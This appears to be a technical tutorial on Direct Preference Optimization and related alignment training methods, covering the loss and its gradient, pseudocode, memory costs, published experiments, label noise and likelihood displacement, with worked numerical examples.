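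Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and various KL penalties in place of the clip scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Without a clip or a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because training left the policy far worse than random on one task. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models, but clipping is meant to prevent this kind of collapse during training.

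DPO can also use each pair many times. The training library TRL goes through the dataset three times by default, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. Reusing pairs needs no correction, because the objective is an average over a fixed dataset and stays the same as the model is updated. The risk is overfitting, as in other supervised training.

The DPO loss contains the ratio π_θ/π_ref, which compares the policy with a model that normally stays fixed for the whole run and defines the implicit reward. PPO uses a ratio for a different purpose, comparing the policy with the version that generated the current batch, and replaces that version at every iteration. The DPO loss does not clip its ratio, which fell to about 1/400 for the rejected response in the worked example.

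Many DPO runs do use gradient-norm clipping, a general safeguard in deep learning that is unrelated to probability ratios. If the norm, or overall length, of a batch's gradient is above a limit (1.0 by default in TRL), the software shrinks the whole gradient to that limit. At a limit of 1.0, a gradient with a norm of 4 keeps its direction, and every component becomes a quarter as large. PPO's clip instead removes particular tokens from the gradient, and a PPO run can use both.

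DPO also relies on small updates. Rafailov and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. TRL uses the same rate by default, one-fiftieth of the default in the general-purpose training software it builds on. Lambert recalls that developers took some time after the paper came out to discover that DPO works best with surprisingly low learning rates.

### One DPO step

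In pseudocode, a DPO step looks like this:

```
# B pairs become 2B sequences in a single batch
sequences = concat(prompts + chosen, prompts + rejected)

# one forward pass; log-probability of every token in the text
token_logp = log_prob_of_next_token(policy(sequences), sequences)

# mask = 1 on response tokens, 0 on prompt and padding
response_logp = sum_over_tokens(token_logp * mask)
policy_w, policy_l = split(response_logp)

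# same computation with the frozen reference model, or stored values
ref_w, ref_l = reference_logp(sequences)

delta = (policy_w - ref_w) - (policy_l - ref_l)
loss = mean(-log_sigmoid(beta * delta))

compute_gradient(loss, policy)
clip_gradient_norm(policy, 1.0)      # optional
update(policy)
```

Hugging Face illustrates the data format with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response " blue." and the rejected response " green." Suppose each response has two tokens, the word and the full stop. The policy gives the chosen response's tokens log-probabilities of −0.9 and −0.3, which sum to −1.2, and the rejected response's tokens −4.0 and −0.4, which sum to −4.4. If the reference model's sums are −1.4 and −3.9, the log-ratios are +0.2 and −0.5, and Δ is 0.7. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.07 and the loss is 0.659, slightly below the starting value of 0.693.

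Putting both responses in one batch lets the software run the policy once instead of twice. The mask excludes padding, the filler tokens that bring all sequences in a batch to the same length. Without the mask, padding would distort Δ, because the two responses usually have different amounts of it. Unmasked prompt tokens would cancel in Δ, because they come before the response and so have the same log-probability in both sequences. But they would still distort the separate rewards that developers monitor for the chosen and the rejected response.

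The code computes log-sigmoid as one function because, when the margin m is very negative, σ(m) would otherwise round to zero and its logarithm would be minus infinity. TRL also turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the policy and an identical reference model would give the same response different log-probabilities, so Δ would start as random noise instead of zero.

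Truncation can silently remove the training signal from a pair. By default, TRL cuts each sequence after 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. If two responses differ only after that point, the truncated responses are identical, so Δ stays at zero and the pair contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Models in memory

A model in training uses much more memory than a frozen one, because the software also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per parameter for a trainable model and 2 for a frozen one. The table applies these figures to models with 7 billion parameters.

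| Method | Trainable models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reward model, reference model | 280 GB |
| GRPO | policy | reference model, plus any reward model | 140 GB, plus any reward model |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 140 GB |
| DPO with stored reference values | policy | none | 126 GB |

Most of the difference between PPO and DPO comes from the critic. The figures assume that all the networks are the same size, but, as *HetRL* (2025) points out, the reward model and critic can have a different architecture from the policy, and a smaller critic would reduce the difference. The figures also leave out the intermediate results that a network stores while processing a batch, which can be large for long responses. The computing resources PPO needs were an obstacle for researchers in 2023. *Efficient RLHF* includes no experiments with full PPO training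 because of what it calls the extreme cost. Its experiments trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, and left the original weights unchanged.

The last row of the table is possible because neither the pairs nor the reference model changes. Before training, the software can run the reference model over the dataset once and store two numbers per pair, after which the model no longer has to be in memory. For Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues, these numbers take up less than 1.5 megabytes. In the survey's accounting, the reference model uses only 2 of the 20 bytes per parameter, so removing it saves 10% of the memory. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, gives a figure of about 50% of peak memory, which would be right if both models took up the same amount. With LoRA adapters there is usually no second copy to remove, because switching the adapters off turns the policy back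 into the reference model.

Storing the values also saves computation. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the reference model accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic in an ordinary DPO step. With stored values, the reference model runs once per pair instead of three times over three passes through the data. TRL doesn't support this option for streamed datasets or for runs that periodically update the reference model, because the stored values would be missing or out of date.

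### What to monitor

TRL records most of the following quantities automatically during training.

| Quantity | What it measures | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | average of −log σ(m) | starts at 0.693 and should fall |
| Chosen and rejected rewards | β times each log-ratio | both start at zero; they show which response moved |
| Margin | difference between the two rewards | should rise, on new pairs as well |
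| Accuracy | share of pairs with a positive margin | a gap between training pairs and new pairs suggests memorisation |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | the policy's own values, without the reference model | a steep fall for chosen responses |
| Gradient norm | length of the gradient before clipping | sudden spikes |
| Entropy | how widely the policy spreads probability over next tokens | a collapse towards zero |

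Accuracy can be close to zero on the first step because both rewards are zero and TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen reward is strictly higher.

The KL divergence from the reference model is missing from this list. It is an average over responses that the policy generates, so it cannot be computed from the log-ratios of the training pairs. PPO generates such responses as part of training, but a developer using DPO has to stop now and then to generate them from a set of test prompts. The developer also needs these responses to find problems such as excessive length or repetition.

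### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. For film reviews, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to continue openings of two to eight tokens with positive sentiment. The sentiment classifier that had labeled the pairs also served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how well each method optimized the RLHF objective. They did 22 training runs, including runs at four target KL values for PPO and four values of β for DPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model on test prompts.

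DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of learning a reward model. PPO with true scores optimizes the objective directly, and no method can exceed the objective's optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it in these runs. The researchers had tried both an off-the-shelf implementation of PPO and one they had tuned themselves, but more tuning might still have narrowed the gap.

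The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and used human preferences that an earlier project had collected on another model's summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's, sometimes to the level of GPT-J without fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so DPO may have had room to improve.

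They also had volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, compare the two models' summaries directly. The volunteers judged 150 pairs of summaries, with two people assigned to each, and preferred DPO at a temperature of 0.25 to PPO at 0 in 58% of 272 judgments. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if the judgments were independent, but it is somewhat larger because most pairs account for two judgments. In the same matchup, GPT-4 picked DPO 54% of the time when asked to pick a precise and concise summary, but only 47% when asked simply which summary covered the main points better. The 61% and 57% come from the first prompt, which agreed better with people overall.

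The DPO and PPO summarisation models also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in training. At a temperature of 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. PPO had also trained on unlabeled Reddit posts, which DPO can't use, but this gave it no visible advantage on news.

For the third task, dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model as a baseline but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 responses to each query and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO, applied to Pythia-2.8B, performed about as well as this compute-heavy procedure. It was also the only computationally practical method in the test that improved on the chosen responses in the dataset, again according to GPT-4.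 GPT-4 was not always a reliable judge. Asked "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model gave the right answer and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's chosen response, the wrong answer "11", as direct and accurate.

None of the models in these tests had more than 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. Lambert now thinks DPO's performance ceiling is slightly lower than that of online methods.

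## How the gradient weights each pair

A training step moves the network's parameters θ against the gradient of the loss, ∇L. The parameters affect the DPO loss for a pair, −log σ(m), only through the margin m. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)σ(−m), so the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dm = −σ(m)σ(−m)/σ(m) = −σ(−m)

The margin contains four log-probabilities, but the two from the frozen reference model don't depend on θ and drop out when we differentiate:

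∇m = β · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of the two:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The factor β is the same for every pair. The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The pair weight σ(−m), a number between 0 and 1, scales the pair's contribution to the step. It equals the modelled probability that the rejected response wins. Logistic regression has the same factor, the label (here 1) minus the predicted probability (here, that the chosen response wins).

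Rafailov and colleagues give this formula correctly in the main text of their paper. In the appendix derivation, they mistakenly swap the two responses inside the loss and get a weight of σ(m), which would grow as the model learned a pair.

### The weight at different margins

The table compares the pair weight with the corresponding factor for the hinge and squared losses. For each loss, this factor is the negative of its slope at that margin.

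| Margin m | Δ at β = 0.1 | DPO, σ(−m) | Hinge | Squared, 2(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 nats | 0.88 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 (the worked example) | 5 nats | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 nats | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 50 nats | 0.007 | 0 | −8 |

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every pair has an initial DPO weight of 0.5. The weight can at most double, but it can shrink almost to zero. In the worked example, it has fallen to 0.38, about three-quarters of its initial value.

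Because easy pairs get small weights, the hard pairs largely determine the update. If 63 pairs in a batch of 64, the size that Rafailov and colleagues used, have a margin of 5 and the other has a margin of −2, that one pair supplies about two-thirds of the batch's total weight.

The hinge loss gives every pair below a margin of 1 the same weight, however badly the model misorders it. The squared loss sets no upper limit on the weight of badly misordered pairs. It also gives pairs beyond the target margin a negative weight, so the update pushes the chosen response's probability down and the rejected one's up.

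The DPO weight measures errors in the implicit reward, so it can become tiny while the policy still ranks the two responses wrongly. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by 60 nats, and training has reduced that margin to 10 nats. Δ is then 50 nats, and the weight is 0.007 at β = 0.1. The pair now contributes little to the gradient, although the policy still makes the rejected response about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found such low ranking accuracy in finished DPO models.

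### Does the weight prevent degeneration?

Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight important because a language model can degenerate when the method omits it. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second term. At α = 1, the update follows the bracketed term in the DPO gradient but gives every pair a weight of 1.

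They ran this baseline on film reviews with four values of α between 0.05 and 1. They left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses there were generally meaningless. As examples, they print two of its summaries of Reddit posts, sampled at a temperature of 1, which both consist almost entirely of the word "when".

The mathematics supports the claim, though two samples are thin evidence for it. Lowering the log-probability of the rejected response can improve the unlikelihood objective without limit, but the log-probability of the chosen response cannot rise above zero. In the worked example, the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −43 nats, so raising it can improve the objective by at most 43 nats. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that any objective that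 only lowers the probability of given text has no lower bound and doesn't specify what the model should learn instead. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), attributes a counterintuitive "squeezing effect" to badly applied updates of this kind.

The baseline also lacks a reference model. The reference model drops out of the bracket and affects DPO's gradient only through the weight, so fixing the weight at a constant also removes the reference model's influence. The 2023 experiment therefore can't show whether stable training requires a reference model or just a weight that shrinks.

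SimPO, a later variant, helps to separate the effect of the weight from that of the reference model. It keeps a logistic weight but has no reference model, and computes its margin from log-probabilities averaged over each response's tokens. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with both methods and tested them on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. SimPO scored 66.5%, 60.9% and 73.9%, and DPO scored 65.1%, 60.6% and 71.9%. Training can evidently stay stable without a reference model as long as the weight shrinks. The logistic shape doesn't seem to be essential either, since Tang and colleagues got similar results from losses with quite different slopes. A cleaner test of the 2023 claim would change DPO's weight and hold everything else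 fixed, including the number of steps.

### One weight for two responses

The same weight scales the updates for both responses. Wang and colleagues show that, at any point in training, the DPO gradient is the sum of two gradients: one from weighted supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and one from an objective that lowers the rejected response's log-probability with the same weight. This holds if the software treats the weight as a constant when differentiating.

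Wang and colleagues used this split to find out what each part contributes. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and collected the finished model's responses to new prompts. They then measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each part of the gradient moved the model towards those final responses. On new UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen part accounted for most of the movement towards the final responses, and the rejected part had no clear effect. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the chosen part moved the model towards its final responses early in training and the rejected part moved it away, but these effects later reversed. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed a similar change.

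These results suggest that the best balance between the two parts may change during training. Wang and colleagues built variants that adjust the balance by training stage, and report that they outperform the standard methods in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

Xu and colleagues varied the balance directly by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a constant γ. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the push against the rejected response. They trained Qwen3-8B on 11,600 examples from MATH, a set of competition problems, with correct solutions as chosen responses and incorrect ones as rejected. On 50 hard training pairs, average accuracy was 66% at γ = 0, 91% at 0.25, 97% at 0.5, 87% at 0.75 and 89% at 1. On easier school-level problems, accuracy was 100% at every γ above zero that they tried.

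Training against the rejected response clearly helped with the hard problems. It is less certain that half strength works better than full strength, because ordinary DPO ranged from 82% to 98% over three random seeds.

### Why margins grow slowly

Because the weight shrinks as the margin grows, each further gain takes longer than the one before. Xu and colleagues work out how much longer in a simplified setting with only two possible responses and infinitely small training steps. The log-ratio gap then grows at a rate proportional to the weight:

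dΔ/dt = β · σ(−βΔ)

where t is training time, in units that absorb the learning rate. For a pair that starts at a margin of zero, the solution is

e^m + m − 1 = β²t

Once m is well above 1, the exponential dominates the left side, so m is approximately log(β²t). Reaching a margin of 1 takes 2.7 units of β²t, a margin of 2 takes 8.4, and a margin of 5 takes 152. Going from 4 to 5 takes about 35 times as long as going from 0 to 1. With a constant weight of 1, the margin would equal β²t, so it would be 152 by the time DPO's margin reached 5.

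Under IPO's squared loss, the gap instead approaches its fixed target exponentially.

To test these predictions, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA adapters on 500 MATH problems. Their "margin" is the gap in nats before multiplication by β. With DPO the gap reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps, while with IPO it fluctuated around its target of 5. On six other models, DPO's gap ended between 204 and 629 nats, and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2. Across random seeds, DPO's gap ranged from 152 to 2,219 nats after 1,000 steps, while IPO's stayed between 4.9 and 7.1.

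The contrast between the two losses is therefore robust, but the logarithmic curve is less well established. It explained 85% of the variance in the main DPO run. In a smaller experiment with several responses per prompt, Xu and colleagues compared a logarithmic curve with a straight line. The logarithmic curve fitted better with 4 and 16 responses, and the line fitted better with 8. Each fit used only six data points, and Xu and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

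The size of the gaps is also hard to explain with the simplified model. At the β of 0.1 that Xu and colleagues used, a gap of 1,540 nats is a margin of 154, which gives a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁷. A pair with that weight contributes almost nothing to widening its own gap. Updates for other pairs must have widened it, probably with help from the Adam optimiser, which scales up small gradients. Xu and colleagues absorb both effects into an "effective β" that they fit to the data. The fitted value was about 1/4.4 of the real β with 500 problems and about 1/1.9 at full scale, and they cannot predict it in advance.

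### Refreshing the reference model

A shrinking weight can also end learning too early. One remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. All log-ratios then return to zero and all weights to 0.5. For a pair with a margin of 5, this makes the weight about 75 times larger.

Xu and colleagues tried several refresh intervals with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, using maths solutions that the model itself generated. The table gives the best accuracy in each run.

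| Method | Reference model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | frozen | 50% |
| DPO | refreshed every 2,000 steps | 68% |
| DPO | refreshed every 1,000 steps | 71% |
| DPO | refreshed every 500 steps | 71% |
| DPO | refreshed every 200 steps | 73% |
| SimPO | none | 75% |

Even the longest interval closed 18 points of the 25-point gap between DPO and SimPO. Xu and colleagues conclude that the frozen reference model limited DPO's performance by letting the weights decay.

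The results fit that explanation but don't prove it. A refresh also moves the point from which DPO measures change, so the policy can move much further from the original model, and the table doesn't show how this affects the model's text. In a separate experiment, SimPO's divergence from the starting model was 82 times DPO's. SimPO's weight also shrinks as its margins grow, so a decaying weight alone can't explain why SimPO did better than DPO. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, which keeps margins smaller, may explain part of the difference.

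### Mislabeled pairs

The weight depends only on the margin, so a mislabeled pair gets a large weight if the model has learned the right preference. For example, if an annotator clicked on the wrong response and the margin is −5 as a result, the weight is 0.993.

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the model has learned a margin of 3 in favor of the truly better response in every pair. Each correctly labeled pair then has a weight of 0.047, and each mislabeled pair has a weight of 0.953. The mislabeled pairs supply 69% of the total weight, and their gradients push the model toward the worse response.

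The two groups are in balance when the margin is 2.2. The correctly labeled pairs then have a weight of 0.1 and the mislabeled pairs 0.9, so their total pushes are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9. If the model has no way to tell the groups apart, the margin settles there. For a general error rate ε below one half, Xu and colleagues derive a resting point of

m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

which is the log-odds that a label is correct. Random errors thus put a limit on DPO's margins that clean data doesn't. IPO already has a finite target, and errors only move it closer to zero, from 5 nats to 4 in the setting above if ε is 0.1.

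Xu and colleagues tested the formula by swapping some of the labels in their maths data. With the effective β fitted to the clean data, the formula predicts gaps of 130, 97 and 61 nats for error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The measured gaps were 114, 97 and 64, against 1,041 with clean labels. This is the closest quantitative match in the paper. But the formula describes a model that learns a common preference from all the pairs. A network that memorises individual labels can fit the wrong ones too, and then nothing limits the margins.

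**Label smoothing** builds the same limit into the loss. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described this version in a 2023 note, and it goes by the name cDPO. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The pair weight becomes (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m), which simplifies to σ(−m) − ε. It is zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and negative for larger m. With β = 0.1, training therefore pushes each pair's Δ toward 22 nats.

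**Robust DPO**, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects for the errors instead. It subtracts a multiple of the loss for the swapped labels:

L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong at random, this loss has the same average as the ordinary DPO loss would have with correct labels. This loss gives each pair the weight σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

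| Margin | DPO | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 |

Neither method identifies the mislabeled pairs. Smoothing subtracts 0.1 from every weight, so a mislabeled pair at a margin of −5 still has a weight of 0.893. Smoothing does remove the incentive to make margins extreme. Robust DPO adds 0.125 to every weight, including those of the mislabeled pairs. The additions to the correctly labeled pairs outweigh those to the mislabeled pairs nine to one, which is just enough to cancel the average effect of the errors. But the robust DPO weight never reaches zero, and the loss has no lower bound. A network that can fit every pair separately could keep lowering the loss by widening the margins, much as in unlikelihood training.

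In the IFEval comparison by Xu and colleagues, DPO with smoothing scored 64.1%, 59.8% and 70.6% on the three models, about a point below ordinary DPO on average. They suggest that a frozen reference model already limits the margins, so smoothing only removes useful signal. This is hard to reconcile with their proof that DPO's margins have no limit on clean data.

Adding smoothing with ε = 0.05 to SimPO raised its scores by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, although the smallest gain was well within the noise. The exact value of ε made little difference to preference accuracy, which stayed between 49% and 52% in a sweep from 0.01 to 0.2. Over the same range, the final gap fell from 1,605 to 341 nats. A fall was expected, but the gaps were 25 to 35 times larger than the formula gives with the real β. None of these runs used deliberately corrupted labels, so they don't test smoothing under the conditions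 for which Mitchell intended it.

### Should hard pairs count for more or less?

DPO already emphasises pairs that the model gets wrong. Some researchers go further and train only on hard pairs, while others reduce their influence.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for training on hard pairs. They use a DPO-trained model and its reference model to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair in a dataset, then train a different model on the pairs with the smallest gaps. They point out that among pairs with a positive gap, those closest to zero have the largest pair weight. The DPO-trained model is also most uncertain about these pairs, so their labels should carry the most information.

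The method was tested on four datasets, one with human preferences and three synthetic, both for training reward models and for DPO. With 10% of the data, it beat five other selection methods, and it beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. Keeping between 10% and 15% of the data worked best.

The result is useful for saving computation, but the gradient argument doesn't fully explain it. The weights in that argument come from the selecting model. In the model trained afterward, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 under DPO. The size of a pair's gradient also depends on the bracketed term, which can differ greatly between pairs.

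Qi and colleagues also rank pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute value. The top-ranked pairs are therefore those where the selecting model most confidently disagrees with the label. If 10% of a dataset were mislabeled and the selecting model were always right, the chosen tenth would consist entirely of errors. The good results suggest that these datasets were far from that extreme, but the method could fail badly on noisier data.

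The argument for reducing the influence of hard pairs is that all pairs update the same network, so hard pairs can shrink the margins of easy ones. Xu and colleagues show that the change in one pair's gap is a sum over all the training pairs, where each term is the other pair's weight multiplied by the dot product of the two pairs' gradients. Once most pairs are easy and have tiny weights, the few hard ones dominate the sum. If their updates reduce an easy pair's margin, it keeps shrinking until the easy pair's own weight is large enough to offset them.

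Their evidence for this is mixed. When they varied γ, they counted how many of the 50 tracked pairs rose above a gap of 100 nats and later fell back below it. According to their theory, a larger γ should concentrate the gradient on hard pairs sooner, making such collapses more likely. The counts were 47 at γ = 0.25, 9 at 0.5, 45 at 0.7 and 4 at γ = 1, which is ordinary DPO. They acknowledge that their account of collapse and recovery doesn't fully explain the uneven accuracy in this experiment.

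FocalPO, a DPO variant from 2025, applies the argument by reducing the loss on pairs that the model misorders, so that training concentrates on those it already orders correctly. Multiplying DPO's weight by σ(m), the modelled probability that the chosen response wins, is a simple way to illustrate such a change. The new weight is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.105 at both −2 and 2, and 0.007 at both −5 and 5. Mislabeled pairs at −5 would then have almost no influence, but the same would be true of correctly labeled pairs at −5, from which the model may have the most to learn.

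Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which is based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, has a weight with a similar bell shape. In tests by Xu and colleagues, KTO scored 64.2%, 60.4% and 72.2% on IFEval, within a point of DPO on all three models, below it on two and above it on one. On preference accuracy, it beat DPO in five of six combinations of model and data, by 1.4 to 5 points. KTO differs from DPO in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving misordered pairs less weight.

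## What the updates do to the probability of each response

The DPO gradient has one term for each response, and both terms change the same network weights. Each term therefore also affects the other response's probability, and together they can make both responses less likely while the loss falls.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*, meaning that training reduces the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses goes down. The worked example was mild: the chosen response lost one nat and the rejected one lost six. The drop can be much larger in real runs. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained the small model Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. On average, chosen responses lost 11.9 nats and rejected ones lost 26.4. A loss of 11.9 nats makes a response about 150,000 times less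 likely.

### The inner product of the two gradients

Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the network's weights, and g_l for that of the rejected response. One step of plain gradient descent on a single pair moves the weights by C(g_w − g_l), where C is the product of the learning rate, β and the pair weight. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this movement:

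change in log π_θ(y_w|x) ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

change in log π_θ(y_l|x) ≈ C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

Here ‖g‖² is a gradient's squared length, and the inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large and positive when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) derives these formulas and calls the effect *gradient entanglement*.

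Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. In units of C, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. The gap between them grows by 3, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely. The table adds two variations.

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
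|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap always changes by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which can't be negative. In the last row both responses become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is something the model should never write. Yuan and colleagues saw the two probabilities both fall together and rise together in training runs on Reddit summaries.

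An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the chosen response's probability can fall only if its gradient is shorter than the rejected one's. The gradients must also point in similar directions, with the cosine of the angle between them greater than the ratio of the chosen gradient's length to the rejected one's. In the example, the cosine is 5/6 and the ratio is 2/3. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer. There are two reasons to expect this in many datasets. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so a long rejected response tends to have a large one. A token's gradient also shrinks as the model assigns the token a higher probability, and SFT on the chosen responses has usually raised the probability of their tokens.

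### One token, with and without shared parameters

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are also called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose that both responses are one token long and that every token's logit is a separate adjustable number. A DPO step then raises the chosen token's logit by C, lowers the rejected token's by C and leaves the others alone. The chosen log-probability changes by

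C · (1 − p_w + p_l)

where p_w and p_l are the two tokens' probabilities. This is always positive. With probabilities of 0.5 for the chosen token, 0.3 for the rejected one and 0.2 for the rest, the changes are +0.8, −1.2 and −0.2 in units of C. (Yuan and colleagues print the signs of p_w and p_l the other way round, which also gives a positive number.)

The chosen token's probability must therefore rise if the logits are independent, and any fall must come from parameters that affect several logits at once. In a real model, each token's logit is the dot product of a *hidden state*, a list of numbers the network computes from the text so far, and the token's own vector, called its *unembedding*. Yuan and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that the chosen token's probability still rises if training changes only the unembeddings. If training also changes the hidden state, it affects all the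 logits at once, and the rise is no longer guaranteed.

A toy model whose hidden state is a single number shows how this can go wrong. The unembeddings are −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never", and the model starts with probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. Training on a pair with "No" as the preferred response and "Never" as the rejected one pushes the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If training lowers the hidden state by 3 and leaves the unembeddings alone, the logits change by +3, −3 and −6. The probability of "Never" falls almost to zero, and the gap between the logits of "No" and "Never" grows by 3, which lowers the loss. But the probability of "No" also falls, from 90% to 4%, while that of "Yes" rises from 5% to 96%.

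Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and the answer was a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

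| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" in several spellings, "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
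| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues call the first kind of displacement benign and the second catastrophic. They got similar results with models that had not gone through SFT and with IPO's squared loss. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to long responses, to many pairs competing for limited capacity, or to the SFT stage. All of these may make it worse, but it can occur without any of them.

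Their theory covers both kinds. The update pushes the chosen token's log-probability down more when its unembedding has a large inner product with the rejected token's. Tokens whose unembeddings align with the difference between the two gain the most. If two answers mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one from the other removes most of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction may favor an unrelated or opposite token. In the toy model, the difference between "No" and "Never" points towards "Yes".

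### Longer responses that share most of their text

Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses of equal length that differ in one word. Before that word, the responses are identical, so the push up from the chosen response and the push down from the rejected one cancel. At the differing word, the chosen token's probability rises, as in the single-token case. After it, the responses contain the same tokens in slightly different contexts. The chosen response pushes each shared token up and the rejected response pushes it down, and the push is stronger where the model gives the token a lower probability. The analysis assumes that this probability is lower after the rejected word, so the net effect is downwards if the two contexts are similar enough to share parameters fully.

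For example, suppose the model gives the chosen word a probability of 0.9 and the rejected word 0.05. The update raises the chosen word's log-probability by 0.15C. Suppose also that each later token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected word, and that only one other token is possible at each position. The log-probability of each later token in the chosen response falls by 0.06C. Two such tokens reduce the total by 0.12C, which is less than the first word's gain, but three reduce it by 0.18C, so the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely.

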